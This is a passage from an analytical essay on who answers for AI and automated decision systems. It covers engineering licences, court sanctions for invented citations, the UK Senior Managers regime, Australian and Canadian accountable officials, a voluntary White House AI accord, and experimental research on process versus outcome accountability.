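Horizon revived the question in Britain, where BCS, the professional body for computing, called for people in high-stakes IT jobs to be registered and meet independent standards. In the United States, NSPE (2023) wants people who design, develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, goes further in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposing that AI engineers be required to have a licence to build commercial products, and that their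 profession set technical standards and discipline those who break them. Courts could then judge engineers against what competent colleagues do, as they judge doctors.

The ACM's objection is still partly valid, because a profession can hold its members only to practices it has agreed on. The objection applies less to a product with a definite purpose. A licensed engineer could certify that she had tested the insurer's system on patients who live alone, and refuse to release it if it sent too many of them home early. It is less clear what her signature would mean for a general-purpose language model. She could not meet North Carolina's requirement to reproduce the output without the model, and she could not know all the ways customers would use it. She could certify which tests the company had run and that it had reported the results honestly. That is much less than an engineer certifies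 about a beam, but it would have helped the subpostmasters if someone at Fujitsu had needed to certify as much about Horizon.

### Employers, hidden errors and empty signatures

A licence gives a doctor a reason to refuse bad work, but her employer usually decides how much work she gets. The federation of medical boards holds doctors responsible for using AI properly, but only recommends that hospitals and insurers train them and show them how well each tool performs. Medical boards license doctors and have no similar power over hospitals. If a hospital buys a poor tool and allows five minutes per patient, the doctor risks her licence, while the hospital's managers risk nothing comparable. She could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over, and a professional body could confirm that blame.

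Engineering regulators can partly address this problem by regulating firms as well as individuals. PEGNL issues permits to firms and requires them to have their own policies on AI, including approved tools and workflows. It can therefore ask a firm why it expected one engineer to check 50 designs a week. California's AB 1979 would similarly put a duty on the facility. These arrangements seem fairer than relying on the individual licence alone. They also make it easier for an employee to complain, because she can tell her manager that the firm is at risk too.

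Professional bodies also depend heavily on complaints. Florida's state board found that a man without an engineering licence had forged the signature of his father, an engineer who had died in 2018, hundreds of times on inspection reports. According to ENR's *Florida Board*, the case began when someone noticed irregularities in the reports. They covered plumbing, electrical and mechanical systems, where faults may be noticed sooner or later. But a patient who goes home too early and falls may blame her own clumsiness, in which case no one complains.

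A signature can also stay in use after it has lost its meaning. In the US Virgin Islands, an engineer let another man put his seal on land surveys. He was not a licensed surveyor and had not visited the properties. A student had made the seal on a computer, misspelling the engineer's name, and it was part of the template for every survey. The man who used it told the licensing board that "everyone does it", according to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*. The board suspended both men's licences. In November 2025 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) also cited an engineer for sealing work that he had neither done nor supervised. Neither case needed AI, but AI increases the temptation to seal unchecked work because it produces plans that look finished faster than anyone can check them.

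One remedy is to question the signer. North Carolina's engineers must be able to answer such questions, and a regulator could test this by choosing a few sealed plans at random each year and asking the engineer to explain a decision in each. The man in the Virgin Islands could not have said where a boundary ran. Random checks would also find errors that nobody had complained about. According to training slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026), the North Carolina board can already impose penalties short of revoking a licence, such as further education, re-examination and limits on what a person may work on.

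### Whether sanctions have changed conduct

Invented citations provide the most evidence, because courts publish their decisions and Charlotin counts them. When *Mata v. Avianca* made headlines in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to stop other lawyers from citing invented cases. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called this expectation naive.

By late December 2025 the database contained 712 decisions, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), gave the total as 1,545 on 4 June 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software, reports that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them American. These totals imply fewer than two new decisions a day in 2025 and about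 five a day in 2026.

The fines have clearly not stopped the problem, but the figures do not rule out some effect. Many more lawyers use AI than in 2023, opposing lawyers and judges have learned to look for invented cases, and some entries may be older decisions that Charlotin found later. The total also includes people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. The pace has stayed roughly level in 2026, at 5.3 a day up to June and 5.0 since. If lawyers' use of AI kept growing, the share who fail to check its output may have fallen.

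Fines alone may do little to deter lawyers from filing unchecked briefs. Suppose a lawyer saves two hours, worth $600 to her, by not checking a brief, and that courts catch one unchecked brief in 200 and impose a $1,000 fine. She would pay an average of $5 per unchecked brief. An order to tell her client and the bar would probably deter her more, because she could lose the client. Raising the chance of being caught would also help, and checking citations is inexpensive. Charlotin has built an automatic checker, and a court could run something similar on every filing.

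A court could also test whether a rule like Florida's works. It could check a random sample of 2,000 filings for nonexistent cases before the rule takes effect and another 2,000 a year later, then compare the change with that in a neighbouring state without the rule. Comparing lawyers' filings with those of people who represent themselves would show whether the threat to a licence makes a difference. If invented citations fell only among lawyers, that would be good evidence that professional duties change conduct, though only for errors a computer can detect. An insurer's regulator could run the same test on decisions to send patients home only if a clinician examined the patients.

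## Naming one person to answer for a system

The manager who set the insurer's 14-day limit has no professional licence to lose, and neither do the people who wrote its software. Their employer or the government could still appoint a named accountable person to answer for the system before anything goes wrong. A patient sent home too early because of the system would then not have to find out which department made the mistake. But the person appointed might not be able to switch the system off, learn what it does to people or pay to put things right.

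### The British regime for senior managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) checks that banks and insurers are run safely.

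Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she answers for. A regulator can penalise her personally if it shows that the firm broke a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, that she was responsible for managing the activity at the time, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent or stop the breach.

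Suppose the insurer is British and its operations director answers for the system that ends payments. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to ordinary customers. The insurer might therefore break the rules by sending home patients who cannot climb their stairs, even if their contracts allow it. The FCA would then ask what the director had done. If she had tested the system on old files and checked every month how many patients could not walk on day 14, and the vendor had then changed the model without telling her, she would have a good defence. If she had never asked how the system was working, she could not excuse herself by saying she had left the details to the manager.

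The law Parliament passed in 2013 would have required the director to prove that she took reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this requirement in 2016, and the regulator must now prove that she did not. This is fairer to someone facing a penalty, but it sometimes lets her escape one by saying little. A scheme could avoid this by requiring her to explain herself in every case, while leaving the burden of proof with the regulator when it wants to punish her.

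### Who answers for AI

No post in the senior managers regime is specifically for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects regulators to look mainly to whoever holds the chief operations function, which covers a firm's internal operations and technology. According to the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), many firms that responded to a consultation thought existing structures, including the regime, were enough to address the risks of AI. They had an interest in saying so, since they would have to comply with any stricter rules.

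The House of Commons Treasury Committee disagreed, concluding in January 2026 that the regulators and the finance ministry were not doing enough about AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI, including how much assurance (evidence that a system works as it should) it expects from them. The operations director needs to know how much testing of a learned system would be enough.

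The FCA agreed in March to share examples of good and poor practice. It published them on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026), which has 20 short case studies and creates no new rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA wants senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to seek expert help where they need it. The FCA had found that some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When problems emerged, nobody had a clear route for reporting them or challenging a decision, and when the firms tried to add governance later, they left gaps in accountability. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it.

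In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complained that the FCA's findings did little to clarify what it expects. He has a point, because advice to take reasonable steps adds little for a director who already has a duty to take them. She still has to guess whether to test the system on 500 old files or 50,000, and whether she may rely on the vendor's figures. The regulators have been more specific about cyber attacks. In November they proposed guidance that would use a national assessment framework as a key benchmark. In *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), A&O Shearman expects it to influence how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps. A benchmark for automated decisions would help the operations director too, provided she kept looking for problems after meeting it.

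More firms will soon need to decide who answers for their automated systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the 105 firms that completed a full survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had deployed AI agents, though mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The results may not apply to firms that did not take part.

The government is reducing the regime's paperwork. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to notify the FCA of changes to a statement of responsibilities, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026), and the government plans to remove the legislative requirements about these statements. Some of this is reasonable, since a firm can keep good internal records without constantly updating its regulator. But if the insurer makes another director responsible for the payment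 system in January, the FCA's copy may name the wrong person until July.

### What the regime has changed

When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, around 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were describing their own conduct to a regulator. Researchers could learn more by comparing banks with insurers, which came under the regime almost three years later. If upheld complaints fell at banks but not at insurers during those years, that would suggest the regime had improved conduct, although banks were also changing for other reasons.

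Regulators have rarely fined senior managers under the regime, but one case involved a computer system. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform, and many of them could not use their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620. A company in the same banking group had built the platform and told TSB that it was ready. Abarca had not done enough to check this assurance, which rested partly on what subcontractors expected to be able to do.

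Unlike the operators Elish calls moral crumple zones, TSB's chief information officer could have demanded better evidence. But the board had also approved the move, and he would have needed its support to delay the launch. The PRA could at least act against someone who had left the bank, whereas the Australian Public Service Commission could not penalise former officials after Robodebt.

Abarca's mistake resembles a more general problem that Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls "qualification attrition". Doubts and conditions can disappear as an analysis passes from one person or program to the next, even if each does a competent job. For example, a physiotherapist might write that a patient can go home if somebody helps her on the stairs. An AI program leaves out the condition when it summarizes the note, and a monthly report counts the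 patient among the 96 percent of hip patients who were ready by day 14. The operations director, who has the authority to set the limit, reads the report and approves it for another year without the information she needs to decide well.

Hill presents a theory without data on how often this happens, but he usefully distinguishes between having more information and having the right information. A 60-page report can bury the condition about the stairs, which a one-page summary can keep. The director also does not need to understand the model's internal workings if she has usable evidence of its limitations. So an insurer could begin to answer the Treasury Committee's question about assurance by requiring every report to the director to state the conditions under which a recommendation holds and name the people who disagreed with it.

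Making one person answer for a system will be difficult in firms where no single department has all the information about it. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* observes that accountability for AI systems, and access to their data and outputs, are typically split between departments such as technology, operations, compliance and risk. A statement of responsibilities can therefore make an operations director accountable for a system whose data she can't access.

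### Accountable officials in Australia and Canada

Since September 2024, Australian government agencies have had to designate accountable officials for AI. These officials make sure their agency follows the government's AI policy, tell the central digital agency about new high-risk uses, and take part in coordination across government. By default, they do not answer for what any particular AI system does. An official could therefore publish every required statement on time while a benefits system sent people incorrect demands for money.

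A second version of the policy, in force since December 2025, comes closer to requiring a named person for each system. Agencies must also assign an accountable owner to each AI use within the policy's scope and keep an internal register of these uses. This should help a minister or an auditor find the right official. It is less help to someone who receives a wrong demand, because she cannot see the register.

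Canada makes the official in charge of a programme responsible for its automated decision system. Under the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, this is normally an assistant deputy minister, a senior civil servant who runs a large part of a department. Before a system is used, the official must complete an assessment that rates its likely impact on a four-level scale. The official must also test the system for bias, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision, and the official needs approval from the head of the department or from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

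The Canadian arrangement has an advantage because the official already controls the staff and money behind the decisions. If too many people win their appeals, she can assign more caseworkers. An Australian accountable official may work in a technology or policy branch and have to ask another branch to assign them. But the Canadian official also has to meet targets for her programme. If she relies on an automated system to meet them, she has a reason not to slow it down, even though she has the power to.

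### A board committee in place of a person

American AI companies have chosen a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It adds no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies promise to monitor their most advanced models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. Each also agrees to designate an independent committee of its board. The committee will receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors and "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry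 Leaders*.

Independent directors have less to lose than a product manager if a release slips, so they may find it easier to insist on repairs. But the agreement does not name a committee member who would answer for a failure to insist. Each director could later say that the committee had decided, which is close to what the British commission complained about. The committee also depends on good reports, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method. A committee could receive a favourable report because its company had chosen an easy test.

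| Scheme | Who answers | What they can stop | What they can see | What they can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British regime | A senior manager, for an area of the business | Whatever her firm allows; the board has the final say | Whatever she asks for, and not asking may count against her | Her department's budget |
| Australian policy | An official for the policy, and an owner for each AI use within its scope | Nothing by virtue of the title alone | The agency's high-risk uses and its register | No money of their own under the policy |
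| Canadian directive | Usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | A launch, until she has assessed the system, and normally the system itself | Test results and monitoring of decisions | The programme's budget |
| White House accord | A committee of the board | No stated power to halt a model, though it must ensure repairs | Reports from internal teams and outside auditors | No stated budget |

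Six executives signed the accord, but they made the promises on behalf of their companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Philosophers have argued for over a decade about whether anyone can take on moral responsibility for a machine by signing a document.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

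Sparrow argued that nobody could justly be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the weapon's actions in advance, even if nothing else connected her to them. In exchange, she would enjoy the prestige of her office. The proposal is useful even before the weapon is used in combat, because an army that cannot find a general willing to accept this responsibility has good reason to doubt the weapon.

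One objection is that a declaration cannot make someone blameworthy. A father who sincerely offers to go to prison in place of his daughter does not become guilty of her burglary, so a court that accepted his offer would punish an innocent man. Similarly, if a general did everything she could to make a weapon safe, signing a declaration does not make her deserve blame for a killing that nobody could have foreseen.

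Maximilian Kiener also rejects the idea that a commander can sign up for blame and punishment. In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), he proposes that people can instead make themselves answerable, before or after a harm, so that others may demand an explanation from them. He compares this to consent, by which people change what others may do to them just by communicating. He later developed the idea with Baum and colleagues for the case of AI agents.

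Kiener's version is more plausible because people create duties by declaration all the time. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat takes on a duty to feed it. If the operations director tells hip patients that she will answer for the payment system, she owes the woman who fell an explanation and some effort to put things right. She may not deserve blame for the fall, but she will deserve blame if she refuses to meet the patient or never checks whether others went home in the same condition, because she will have broken a duty she took on.

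This seems to work only if the director was free to refuse and knew roughly what she was taking on, including how often the system fails. A junior analyst who could not refuse when her boss added "AI system owner" to her job description has accepted very little. The director's acceptance also does not release anyone else, such as a manager who hid from her how many patients could not walk.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

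Whoever holds the named person to account can ask how she made her decisions, which psychologists call process accountability, or how they turned out, which they call outcome accountability. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments, most of which compared people who expected to justify their judgements with people who did not. They found that accountability improved thinking only under certain conditions. People were most careful and self-critical when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience had a legitimate reason to ask, wanted accuracy, and cared more about how people reached their judgements than about a specific outcome.

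People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to move towards it, while those who had already committed themselves often put their effort into defending what they had done. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) showed the second effect in an experiment with business students, who chose which of two beers should get extra marketing money, learned that their choice had done badly, and then divided a further sum between the two. Students who expected to be judged on results put more money into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on how well they made their decisions.

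This suggests that the insurer's board should ask the director how she decides, not how many patients fall. But a larger and longer study, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), by Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, suggests the opposite. It reports a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to be accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their reasoning, both, or neither.

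Forecasters who were accountable for accuracy, for reasoning, or for both forecast better than those accountable for neither. Those accountable only for accuracy did better than those accountable only for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But the reasoning group shared their knowledge more effectively, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Those accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

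The two bodies of research may differ because of how much people could learn from results. Simonson and Staw's students saw one failure and had to react to it. The forecasters answered many questions and found out each time whether they had been right, so luck mattered less and they could improve. An insurer with 4,000 hip patients a year could measure its director's results similarly, if somebody checked on the patients after they went home. A bank that changes its platform once in ten years has too few results for this, so its regulator has to judge the chief information officer more by how he made his decisions.

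In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid, which sometimes missed a problem and sometimes gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Some students were not accountable for anything. The others expected to have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, or a narrower part of the task, such as how fast they responded.

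Students held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Holding them accountable for other parts of the task did not have this benefit. An employer that grades reviewers on speed, as Cigna's monthly scorecards did, should therefore not expect them to catch more errors. The result is more encouraging than those of the recent experiments with doctors, but the students had an easier job because they only had to look at an instrument in front of them to find the correct reading.

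In an earlier simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The study was small, and the pilots who felt accountable may simply have been more careful people. Still, it fits Winograd's view better than most of the evidence does, because the difference seemed to depend on whether the pilots had made the result their own concern.

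### When a bad result brings a penalty

An insurer that tried to produce commitment by fining the director for every patient who falls could do harm, as the experience of American heart surgeons suggests. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' and hospitals' death rates for bypass operations. The figures allowed for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can often see risks that such adjustments miss. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere. They concluded that doctors had begun to operate on healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse results.

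The director could protect herself in much the same way. She could make it harder for frail people to buy insurance, ask every patient to sign a form accepting the risk of going home, or tell her staff not to call patients afterwards, so that fewer falls reached her records. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to create commitment with penalties, because a person who fears for her position has a reason to care about the record rather than the patient. Aviation regulators protect pilots who report their own mistakes for the same reason.

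Judging only her process would not solve the problem. She could keep a file of minutes, training certificates and vendor letters to prove that she had taken reasonable steps, and still never ask whether anyone could walk. An experienced lawyer could help her prepare this file before the system made any decisions.

Someone who shares Winograd's view can reply that answering for a result does not have to mean being punished for it. The director would owe an explanation and repair to any patient who falls, but she would be penalised only if she had failed to look for such problems or to act on them. The heaviest penalty would be for hiding one. An outside clinician would count the falls, so the director could not lower the number by not asking. She would then gain nothing by avoiding bad news, and calling a patient on day 20 would count in her favour even if she learned the patient had fallen.

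This still does not make her care. It gives a caring person fewer reasons to behave defensively, and it makes an indifferent person do some of what a caring person would do. The insurer would also have to appoint people who care about patients, and Finer's doubt about whether anyone can identify them still applies.

### Powers that a named person needs

A board can easily appoint someone to take the blame. To avoid that, the director needs more than Sterz and colleagues require for a reviewer of individual cases, because she also has to change the system and repair what it has done. At the insurer, she would need to be able to:

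- pause the system, for everyone or for a group such as patients who live alone, without permission from anyone whose bonus depends on it, and have staff ready to decide cases in the meantime;
- see whole files, complaints, dissenting opinions and what happened to patients after they went home, including information that the vendor holds;
- spend money on tests, longer stays and compensation without making a new case for each patient;
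- take her concerns directly to the board and the regulator;
- refuse the post, or resign from it and have her reasons recorded;
- limit the number of systems she answers for to those she has time to understand.

Giving the named person a budget may cost the insurer less than it fears. If 3 percent of its 4,000 hip patients a year go home too early, that is 120 people. An extra week of rehabilitation at £2,000 each would cost £240,000, or £60 for each hip patient. She would first have to identify these patients, and would also pay for some who turned out not to need the extra week. An insurer that publishes her name but refuses her this budget probably appointed her for some reason other than protecting patients.

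Reporting to the regulator may also become more routine. Legal 500 reports that the FCA intends to apply its rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. If so, the director could report that the system had nearly sent 30 patients home to flats they could not reach, and her superiors could not easily object.

Although the power to pause the system is the easiest to promise, it may be the hardest to use, since a pause may delay thousands of payments. A regulator could test this power with an unannounced drill on an ordinary working day. It would ask the director to suspend automatic decisions for hip patients, then record how long this took and whose permission she needed. If she needed the finance director's approval, the regulator should name the finance director as accountable alongside her.
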